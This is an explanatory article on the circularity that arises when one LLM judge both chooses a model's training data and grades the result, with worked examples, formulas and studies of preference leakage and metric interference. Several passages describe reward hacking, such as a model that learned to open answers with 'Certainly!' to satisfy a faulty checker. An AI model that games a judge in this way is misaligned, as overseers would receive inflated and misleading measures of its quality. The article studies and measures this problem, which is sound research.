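# Circularity in training language models on an LLM judge's scores, and why the remedies are partial

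## How an LLM judge's scores become training data

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares texts, usually another language model's output. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and studied it as a substitute for human raters of chatbot answers, who are slow and expensive. Developers now use judges to grade finished models' answers (evaluation) and to guide training (supervision). In supervision, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, the judge's scores determine which examples a model learns from, or how strongly it learns from them.

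The same LLM judge often helps choose a model's training data and then grades the trained model. Although some of the gain in its scores is real improvement, some may come from the model having learned to produce whatever that judge over-rewards, which makes the evaluation partly circular.

### What a judge takes in and returns

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate answers. The developer gives it instructions, the question and one or more candidate answers, and its reply contains the verdict. Li and colleagues write this as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidates and R is the result.

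When a judge sees one answer, it normally gives a score, such as 7 out of 10. When it sees two, it chooses A, B or a tie. Single scores blur small differences between answers, as Zheng and colleagues point out, and they can shift when the developer changes the judge model. With comparisons, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and the verdict can depend on the order of the answers. GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three judges that Zheng and colleagues tested, yet when they reversed the order of two very similar answers, its verdict changed 35% of the time. They therefore asked for a verdict in each order and counted a win only if both verdicts agreed.

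A third format breaks the verdict up. The developer supplies a rubric, meaning a written list of criteria, often with weights, and the judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The judge prompt in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) is a plain specimen. In go the question, the response and a numbered list of criteria, and out comes a true or false for each criterion with a one-sentence reason. Ordinary code then turns the verdicts into one number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average,

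r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not.

Suppose an online shop is building a model to advise customers, and a customer writes that her kettle broke after three weeks and asks what she can do. The rubric for this question might give a weight of 1.0 to mentioning the free repair or replacement, 0.7 to explaining how to send the kettle back, and 0.3 to saying how long the process takes. An answer that meets only the first and third criteria scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65.

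Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to write most of their rubrics. The models drafted 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer. In a pipeline like that, a language model writes the scoring criteria as well as applying them.

### Why developers rely on judges

A task with an answer key doesn't need an LLM judge. A script can compare a maths result with the known solution, and a test suite can check a program. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that no such checks exist for open-ended fields such as medicine, and the same is true of customer advice. Two good answers about the kettle may hardly share a phrase, and an accurate answer can be useless because it leaves out the next step. Zheng and colleagues considered it extremely hard to write a rule-based grader for open-ended questions. They also found the older metrics, which count the words an answer shares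 with a reference text, to be of no use for such questions.

People cannot grade answers as fast as training produces them. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions drawn from scientific documents. Each training step used 64 questions with 32 sampled answers each, for a total of 2,048 answers to grade.

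### Four routes from score to training data

The simplest method is filtering. The developer collects many answers, has the judge score them, discards those below a threshold, and fine-tunes the model on the rest, which means training it further to imitate them.

> Kettle answer A, judge's score 9: goes into the training set.
>
> Kettle answer B, judge's score 6: goes in the bin.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a real filter of this kind, used in training a family of open Japanese models of the same name. For most of the fine-tuning prompts, the developers had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, write the reasoning and the answer. The same model then rated each response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the developers kept only responses that scored 5 on all five. For the 50,000 prompts from one mathematics collection,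 27,040 of the responses written at the lowest reasoning setting passed this filter and two earlier ones.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method for human preferences, and the procedure is the same when the labels come from an LLM judge.

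> Chosen: the kettle answer that scored 9.
>
> Rejected: the kettle answer that scored 4.

For LLM-jp-4, the developers sampled four answers per prompt from the model itself, had gpt-oss-120b score most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and paired the best with the worst. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because a model trained on such pairs can learn that longer is better. About 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller model. Scores are unnecessary if the judge compares answers directly. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), which includes an experiment on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the judge examined 382 pairs twice. The 307 on which both passes agreed became preference pairs, some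 for training and some for testing.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves to update the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The developer samples a group of answers to one prompt from the model being trained, has the judge score each answer, and calculates how far each score is above or below the group's average. The update then makes the above-average answers more probable and the below-average ones less probable.

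Suppose the judge scores four answers about kettles 8, 8, 4 and 4, so the group's average is 6. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the two that scored 8 and less likely to give answers like the two that scored 4.

The usual formula also divides by the group's standard deviation: A = (r − mean) / std, where r is an answer's score and A, the "advantage", sets the direction and size of the push. In the kettle example the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the four answers had scored 6.1, 6.1, 5.9 and 5.9, the standard deviation would have been 0.1 and the advantages would still have been +1 and −1. A tiny difference in the judge's scores can therefore move the model as much as a large one, and Bhattarai and colleagues warn about noisy scores especially when a group's rewards are nearly identical. If all the scores tie, the model learns nothing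 from the group, which is why *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes the rate of ties among its measures of how useful a judge is in training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of reward a "proxy objective". Training raises the judge's score, but it improves the quality of the model's output only to the extent that the score tracks quality.

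A judge's scores can also be used to train another judge. Running a large judge thousands of times per training step takes a lot of compute, so a developer may have it score a sample of responses and then train a smaller model to predict those scores.

A large LLM judge gives an answer about a kettle 7 out of 9. A small judge learns to output 7 for that answer, and later replaces the large judge in scoring the customer-advice model.

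Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, built such a chain as a controlled experiment. They had gpt-oss-120b score answers from 0 to 9 and used about 164,000 labelled examples to train judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Those judges supplied the GRPO reward for further models, which gpt-oss-120b then graded. A judge's labels can also be extended to text the judge never scored. For LLM-jp-4, Qwen3-32B rated 450,000 web documents for educational value, and a small classifier learned to reproduce the ratings. The developers ran the classifier over 24.5 billion documents while preparing text for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

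### A customer-advice model from prompts to final report

The online shop's project might run as follows, with invented numbers.

1. The developer collects 10,000 past customer questions and sets 500 of them aside for testing.
2. The current model writes four answers to each of the other 9,500.
3. The judge scores every answer against a rubric. **This is the judge's first appearance.**
4. The developer pairs the best answer to each question with the worst and trains the model on the pairs with DPO.
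5. The old model and the new one both answer the 500 test questions.
6. The judge compares the two answers to each question. **This is its second appearance.**
7. The developer reports that the judge prefers the new model in 70% of comparisons.

The 500 test questions are new to the model, which guards against memorised answers. But the judge in step 6 is the same one whose scores selected the training data in step 3. If it gave undeserved credit to a warm opening sentence or a bulleted list in the training answers, it will probably do so again in the test answers, and the new model will have learned to write them from thousands of examples.

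Published studies have also used the same judge for training and evaluation. Gunjal and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini to compute rewards and again to grade the trained models on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Bhattarai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to compute rewards and to score saved versions of the model on held-out questions. They used those scores to choose which version to report, and the same judge then rated that version at 71.7%, against 26.1% for the model before training. The researchers acknowledge that this result does not rule out reward hacking specific to the judge, meaning a rise in its scores without a matching rise in quality. The model probably did improve in some way, because it also gained an average of 5.13 points across four maths and science benchmarks with fixed answers, though that comes from a single training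 run.

Other developers use a different judge for the final evaluation than for training. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade LLM-jp-4's conversational answers. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* uses gpt-4o-mini for the GRPO reward by default and GPT-5.4 for evaluation. The change is smaller than it looks because OpenAI made all of these judges.

### How developers check a judge against people

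Before relying on a judge, a developer normally has the judge and human raters grade the same fixed sample of outputs, then computes how often they agree. The simplest measure, given in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), is the share of items on which the judge and human reach the same result. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applied a test of this type to 54 judges, using 1,994 samples with three human annotators each.

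How closely an LLM judge agrees with human raters depends a good deal on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups of raters who had scored the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

The figure can also overstate a judge's agreement with human labels if the developer tuned the judge's prompt on the same sample. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) describes a prompt that was tuned on 540 hand-labelled items, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, and then tested on 108 held-out items. DeepSeek's agreement with the human labels, corrected for chance, fell from 0.555 to 0.350. Another judge, Kimi K3, stayed at 0.71 with the same prompt.

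Timing is probably the larger difficulty for a judge that supplies training data. The developer has to validate the judge before using it, so the sample can only contain outputs from models that already exist. In the online shop's case, the human raters would have graded answers by the old model. Training then makes the new model produce more of the kinds of answers the judge scores highly, which may have been rare in the sample. The 80% that Zheng and colleagues report comes from answers by six models from 2023. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about search and retrieval systems, describes the error as "treating a one-time certification as permanent".

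*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a version of this problem in a real customer-support project. The project used GRPO to train two versions of an agent that answers questions about a referral programme. The reward for one version included a judge's score for matching templates of human operators' replies. The judge, which had been calibrated against human annotations, favoured the template-trained version in 74.2% of untied comparisons on held-out conversations. But in a randomised nine-day trial with customers, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the other. Experts who reviewed samples of the conversations found critical errors in 2.8% of those handled by the template-trained version and 0.9% of those handled by the other.

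A conversation can close without the problem being solved, and the judge may well have been right about the templates, but its judgments about them did not lead to a better support agent. Stoianov and colleagues conclude that calibrating a judge against human preferences does not replace a test on live traffic.

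## What makes the evaluation circular

An evaluation is circular when a developer grades a model with the same signal used to train it, so that part of the measured gain comes from the judge's errors, which the model has learned. In the online shop's project, one such error would be the judge's undeserved credit for warm opening sentences.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a similar mistake in data analysis, called "circular analysis" or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. A developer who trains and grades a model with the same judge is reusing the judge rather than the data, even if every test question is new.

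### A search algorithm that grades itself

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz gives an extreme, half-joking example that uses BM25, a standard search algorithm that ranks documents by how well their words match the query. Suppose researchers treat BM25's top 20 documents as the relevant ones and test several search engines, including BM25, against that list. BM25 gets a perfect score whether or not it is good at searching, and an engine that returns an excellent document BM25 ranked 25th loses marks for it.

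Soboroff (2024) argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that no system can outscore the answer key, so whoever or whatever writes the key sets the highest performance the test can measure.

An LLM judge is a milder case because much of what it rewards is actually good. Splitting its score into two parts helps show how much of a reported gain to believe.

### The argument in four premises

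1. A judge's score J is the answer's quality Q plus a judge-specific error B, so J = Q + B.
2. Choosing answers by J favours high B as well as high Q.
3. B depends on features of the text that a model can learn, so the trained model acquires them.
4. The same judge then counts the higher B as a gain.

If Δ is the new model's average minus the old model's, the judge's scores give ΔJ = ΔQ + ΔB. The developer wants to know ΔQ, and ΔB is the inflation.

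Quality here means how good an answer is for the people it is meant for. B is the stable part of the score that depends on anything else, so it excludes random variation between runs of the judge. The first premise can hardly be false, because B is defined as the remainder. However, B might not differ from answer to answer. If a judge gives every answer one point too many, the error is large but does no harm, because the extra point cancels out when the developer compares two models.

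Judges' errors do differ between answers. *Judging the Judges* reports a test of five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type). Four judges preferred the formatted version in 73% to 97% of pairs. Two human annotators, who saw only 30 pairs, preferred it 57% of the time on average. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to the humans at 53%, so the size of B depends heavily on the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) built a benchmark in this way, changing one irrelevant attribute of an answer while preserving its quality. The biases it lists include preferences for longer answers and for "concreteness", meaning specific details such as numbers and complex terminology.

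### What selection picks up

Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed across the model's answers to a question. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and error has one of 0.75. The developer samples four answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The variances of quality and error add, so the standard deviation of the score is √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25. The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept answer's score is on average 1.03 × 1.25 = 1.29 above the mean. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models optimised against an imperfect reward, derives that such a gain divides in proportion to the two variances. Quality therefore accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.5625) = 64% of the gain, and error for the other 36%.

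- Expected gain in quality: 0.64 × 1.29 = 0.82
- Expected gain in error: 0.36 × 1.29 = 0.46
- Gain the judge reports: 1.29 (the parts add up exactly before rounding)

The judge's score overstates the improvement by 56%. Sampling more answers increases both the gain in quality and the gain in the judge's error, but their ratio stays the same. Picking the best of 14 answers raises quality by 1.36 and the error by 0.77, so the judge's score rises by 2.13.

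These figures describe the kept answers, and they apply to the trained model only if its new answers have, on average, the same quality and the same error as the ones it learned from. Training is unlikely to carry over both equally, because opening with a sympathetic sentence is probably easier to learn than who pays the postage on a broken kettle. If training carried over 90% of the error and only half of the quality (invented figures), the model would gain 0.42 in error and 0.41 in quality, and about half of the reported improvement would come from error.

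Assuming a normal distribution is also optimistic. It implies that quality always rises with the score, if more slowly, but in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true score eventually fell as the proxy score rose. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution (*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, 2024). When very large errors are not especially rare, selecting strongly for high scores can worsen results on the true goal.

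### What a model can learn from the errors

Suppose instead that the judge has no stable error, only random noise with the same standard deviation of 0.75. The kept answers still score 1.29 above average, and 0.46 of that still comes from the judge's error. But this error is random and doesn't correspond to anything in the text, so a model trained on those answers gains 0.82 in quality. When the judge scores the model's new answers, the fresh noise averages out to zero, and its scores correctly show a gain of 0.82.

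Noise has a cost, since a judge without any would have found answers 1.03 better. It just doesn't inflate the final result.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for automatic checkers. The chance of a random error depends at most on whether the output is correct. A systematic error depends on the question and the output, so a model can learn to trigger it. They trained small models on arithmetic problems, using an exact checker to which they added errors. Moderate rates of random error mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", one model learned to begin its solutions with "Certainly!"

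Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, apply this distinction to 58 studies and find that it explains most of the apparent conflicts between them. They also list exceptions to the idea that noise does little harm. Noise can lower a model's final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, and in one experiment Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions. This kind of noise lowers the model's quality without teaching it anything that would later raise its score from the judge, so it harms training but doesn't make the evaluation misleading.

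The features that LLM judges over-reward look easy to learn, since any chat model can write more bullets, numbers or words. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), researchers planted biases in a set of answers and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. The model learned to write similar answers to new questions. However, their GPT-based judge scored the model 8.06 before fine-tuning, 8.26 after training on 10 biased answers and 8.85 after training on 10 clean ones. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models acquire such features, but training on these particular biases raised the score less than training on clean answers did.

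Some stable errors do not transfer between questions. If the rubric for one question contains a mistake, the judge will make the same wrong decision about that question every time, but a model gains little from this when it answers a different one. The errors that matter for circularity are triggered by writing habits that a model can carry from question to question.

### When the same scorer returns

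Machine translation offers a clean test of the last premise. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) study what they call metric interference, the use of the same or related metrics to tune and evaluate a system. When a metric M is used to filter training data, they write its score for the resulting model as M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r), where x is the source text, h is the model's translation, r is a reference translation and θ stands for the model's weights. M appears twice because it influenced the weights that produced the text it scores.

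They trained four copies of a small model, Gemma-2B, each on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million translation examples. For one copy, they drew the examples at random. For each of the others, they chose the examples that scored highest on a different automatic quality metric. The results for English to Chinese are below. Higher scores are better on the first two metrics, and lower scores are better on MetricX.

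| Who picked the training examples | CometKiwi score | xCOMET score | MetricX score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | **72.99** | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | **74.75** | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | **2.44** |

Each metric gives its best score to the model trained on its own selection. All three also rate every filtered model above the random one, so filtering probably did help. The table can't show which filter helped most, because the answer changes with the metric. Part of each model's advantage on its own metric could be deserved, if that metric detects a real strength that the other two miss.

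*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) used Perspective API both to filter training text and to grade the resulting models. Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is a toxicity classifier rather than an LLM judge. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. The researchers removed web documents that scored above a threshold and trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. Each model then wrote 25 continuations of each toxic prompt. For the model trained on unfiltered text, at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 on 87% of prompts. With the strictest filter, this fell to 41%.

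Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, so at least some of the gain was real. But Perspective also gives high toxicity scores to harmless text that mentions certain groups. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A filter with that error removes ordinary writing about gay people along with the abuse, and a model that then avoids the subject scores as less toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made their models worse at predicting text in general, and especially text about marginalised groups and text in African-American English.

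The avoidance was far from complete. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest-filtered model's outputs that still scored above 0.5. After the strongest interventions, human raters disagreed with most of the remaining high scores. These false alarms raise the filtered model's measured toxicity, so Perspective's errors both raised and lowered the result, and the fall from 87% to 41% doesn't show which effect was larger.

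Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier to discard toxic outputs during generation, so that Perspective wouldn't both filter and grade them. But they still used Perspective to filter the training data, because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. That is a good reason if the aim is a low Perspective score rather than less toxic text. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and found the same double use across the field. It argues that this made Perspective's systematic errors "invisible at both ends".

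### Where circularity borders on other problems

Test-set contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into the training data. Writing new questions fixes contamination but not circularity, because the judge makes the same error on the new questions. The two problems can overlap when a developer uses the judge to choose among saved versions of a model, as Bhattarai and colleagues did with held-out questions. The winning version may have been lucky on those particular questions, which a fresh set would reveal. It may also have won because it best suited the judge, and that advantage would persist on a fresh set.

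Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. It can occur without any training, whereas circularity can arise even when the judge has only scored another model's text. Usage varies, and *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) applies the phrase "circular judgments" to an LLM that scores text it generated, which it notes can happen by accident through a shared underlying model or a similar prompt. LLM-jp-4 comes close to combining self-preference and circularity, since gpt-oss-120b both wrote and filtered most of its fine-tuning answers. If gpt-oss-120b had also graded the finished model, in place of GPT-5.4, the evaluation would have been circular, with self-preference as the source of the error, because any preference for its own phrasing would have influenced which answers were kept and then raised the final score.

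A model can also pick up the features a judge overrates from the model that generated its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for scores that are inflated because the data generator is related to the judge, whether as the same model, a descendant, or a member of the same family. This can happen even if the judge scored none of the training data. A developer might instead train its model on the model's own answers, selected by GPT-4o-mini, and have GPT-5.4 grade the result. This case is harder to classify. GPT-4o-mini wrote none of the data and GPT-5.4 selected none of it, so neither definition quite fits. Pombal and colleagues' definition does, because it includes metrics that are only spuriously correlated with the one used in training. Their definition seems more useful if it is read to mean that the evaluation is circular to the degree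 that the two judges' errors coincide. In the worked example, the inflation falls from 0.46 to 0.23 if the second judge's errors are as large as the first's and correlate with them at 0.5.

Reward hacking, a rise in the score without a matching rise in quality, happens to the model during training, while circularity is a fault in how the developer measures the outcome. A circular evaluation can overstate the gains of a model that has mostly improved, while a sound one can reveal reward hacking. The "Certainly" model falls between success and hacking, because its arithmetic improved but then stalled below the level that training with a correct checker achieves. Egashira and colleagues treat such failures as a special case of reward hacking. Their evaluation would have been circular if they had reported the faulty checker's score, but they tracked the true number of correct answers throughout.

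### The objection that a good judge's circle is harmless

With a good judge, the circularity sometimes hardly matters. If the standard deviation of the error in the worked example were 0.25 instead of 0.75, the best of four answers would gain 1.00 in quality and 0.06 in error. Few people would object to reporting that as a gain of 1.06.

But a judge's accuracy depends on the answers it compares. A validation sample usually contains answers from several models, some of them bad. During training, the judge often compares a few answers from one model to one question, and these may be nearly equal in quality. If quality among them also has a standard deviation of only 0.25, selecting answers by the same judge's scores adds 0.18 in quality and 0.18 in error, so the measured gain is twice the real one. This overstatement probably grows as the model improves and its bad answers disappear, unless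 the answers also become more alike in the features the judge over-rewards.

"Harmless" could mean either that optimisation still improves the goal or that the judge measures the improvement accurately. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats optimising a proxy as safe for the goal behind it when the two stay positively correlated under optimisation and the expected value of the goal rises to its maximum. The worked example meets this condition even with the larger error, since harder selection always brings more quality. Training on the judge's scores therefore improves the model, but the judge still overstates the improvement by 56%.

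Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found this combination in real search systems. They took the systems submitted to a 2024 track of TREC, a search evaluation programme run by the US standards institute NIST, and re-sorted each one's results using relevance labels from UMBRELA, an LLM judge. The labels were used only to select results when they were produced, not to train the systems. The re-sorting consistently improved the systems by human labels, so UMBRELA was a good judge in the ordinary sense. But when UMBRELA graded the re-sorted results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, while human labels gave the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72.

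The re-sorting also made UMBRELA's ranking of the systems agree less with the human ranking. For the top 60 systems, Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, fell from 0.84 to 0.63. For the top five it was −0.40 after the re-sorting, though that figure is fragile because it covers so few systems and the humans had judged only 27 queries. A developer could still have relied on UMBRELA to detect that re-sorting helps, but not to measure the improvement or identify the best of the top systems.

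In reply to the objection, Soboroff argues that if people really believed a model was a good assessor of relevance, they would use it as the search system. Its labels then couldn't identify a better system. The same would apply to customer advice. If the shop's model learned to mention a legal right that the judge didn't recognize, the judge might well wrongly lower the answer's score, which would hide a real improvement.

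At the other extreme, *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that neither a better model nor calibration can remove the circularity, because the judge's verdict and the text it assesses are the same kind of thing, and one cannot justify the other. This goes too far as a claim about the size of the inflation, because there is none if B doesn't vary between answers. But it is harder to dismiss as a claim about evidence. A reported gain of 1.29 could be 1.29 of quality, or 0.82 of quality and 0.46 of error, and the judge's scores would look the same. The developer needs a measurement that does not depend on that judge to tell the two cases apart.

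## How a judge's preferences pass into a trained model through its data

A model can pick up a judge's preferences by imitating text that the judge or a related model wrote, or by learning from its own answers after the judge has chosen among them. The online shop could train its model to copy 9,500 customer replies written by GPT-4o, or it could have GPT-4o score the model's own replies and train the model on the chosen ones. Copying passes on GPT-4o's layout, tone and sentence rhythm, even if no judge scored them. Training on chosen replies mostly makes the model do more of what it already does sometimes. Both methods are likely to raise the score GPT-4o later gives the model, but copying had more than four times the effect in the one study that compared them directly.

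### Relatedness between the data source and the judge

Li and colleagues mainly studied the copying route in their work on preference leakage. They call the model trained on the data the student. The data source and the judge count as related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and so share much of their design and training data.

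Leakage is the amount by which a related judge scores the student higher than an equally capable unrelated judge would. Because it is hard to be sure that two judges are equally capable, the experiment compares two judges, each related to a different student.

### The preference leakage experiment

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They fine-tuned two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers, which made three students per base model. They used versions without instruction tuning because that stage might already have exposed the models to another LLM's writing. The students then answered the 500 difficult questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, and the same three models that had generated the training answers judged the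 students' answers in pairs.

For two of the Mistral students, the AlpacaEval results were:

| Judge | Wins for GPT-4o's student | Wins for Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge prefers its own student. Both judges evaluated the same two students, so a real difference in quality should have shifted both judges' results in the same direction.

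The preference leakage score (PLS) turns the disagreement into one number:

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and AVG(i, j) is the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). In the example, GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95% across the two judges. The win rate from its own judge is 9.15 points higher, or 19.9% in relative terms. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and the win rate from its own judge is also 9.15 points higher, or 16.9%. The mean of the two relative differences is 18.4%.

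The score of 18.4 points measures how far the judges disagree in favour of their own students. It doesn't mean that leakage raised either student's win rate by that much, because the score can't show how much of the gap came from each judge. GPT-4o's judgments might have been exactly right, and the whole gap might have come from Gemini's.

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores were:

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
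|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row is consistent with a bias that both judges share. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 over-reward the same features and their own writing has those features, both students will have them too, the judges will agree, and the score will be zero. The judges could still overrate both students relative to a model trained on other data.

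A small human check suggests that Gemini accounted for much of the effect. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their majority verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama 3.3. A judge's leakage can also vary with the model it is paired with. With Mistral students, GPT-4o scored about zero when paired with Llama 3.3 and 10.4% when paired with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

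### What changes the amount of leakage

Most of the follow-up experiments used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, for which the starting figure is 23.6%.

Leakage was almost as strong after an extra generation of training. Li and colleagues had the fine-tuned Mistral models write new training answers, then trained fresh Mistral models on them. When the original generators judged the new models, the leakage score was 19.3% with the same prompts and 22.3% with different ones. A developer could therefore pass GPT-4o's habits to a model by training it on a dataset that GPT-4o didn't write.

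Replacing the judges with related models reduced the score more, to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Part of the drop to 2.8% may come from weaker judging rather than relatedness. A weak judge's erratic verdicts pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the score whichever model generated the data.

The researchers also diluted the training data. They kept the total at 30,000 examples but took only 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the related generator. The rest was human writing or text from several other models. Leakage rose with the related generator's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

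Smaller student models tended to show more leakage. The score was 35.4% for Qwen-2.5-3B and 27.9% for the 14-billion-parameter version, though the trend is uneven, and the smallest Qwen-2.5 model scored only 31.1%. Test-set contamination, by contrast, usually affects larger models more because they memorise more. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model may be able to learn only the features that recur constantly, such as formatting. Mathematical questions produced the least leakage, while programming and writing questions produced more.

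### Judges that cannot recognise their students

Li and colleagues tested whether a judge favours its students because it recognises their responses. They asked each judge whether a given response came from a model trained on its data, and the judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as good as guessing. When the judges had to pick their student's response out of two, they were right 30% to 52% of the time. BERT, a small text classifier, could tell which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. The responses therefore carry a signature of their source, which the judges apparently reward without being able to identify it.

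That makes the bias hard to remove by instruction. To test corrections, the researchers collected comparisons that people had already labelled, each including an answer from a model related to GPT-4. They measured bias as how often the judge wrongly chose the related answer minus how often it wrongly rejected it, so zero would mean that its mistakes favoured neither side.

| Correction | Remaining bias |
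|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Paraphrasing the text first | 18.7 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| One overall adjustment to the judge's preferences | 20.7 |
| An adjustment estimated separately for each context | 7.3 |

Only the last one helped much, and it requires a separate set of similar comparisons from which to estimate the bias.

The failure of paraphrasing is a little surprising, because rewriting did help in another experiment. When Qwen-3-8B rewrote the students' answers to remove distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, each change lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Style and format seem to account for a good part of the leakage, but a developer can't rely on rewriting to remove it.

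Public leaderboards provide some evidence of the effect. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 model as judge, while LMArena ranks models by human votes. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena. This evidence is weak because it covers only three models and the two leaderboards differ considerably.

### Tests with newer models

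The three judges in the main experiment date from 2024. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to whether the problem persists, but neither repeats the original design.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found no leakage. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 coaching conversations for dental hygiene students, and the researchers fine-tuned two small models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored the models' answers on seven criteria. If training on more Claude-written text made the Claude judge more favourable, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew. Across the 14 comparisons (seven criteria for each of two models), they clearly rose in three and clearly fell in six. No criterion showed the predicted change in both models.

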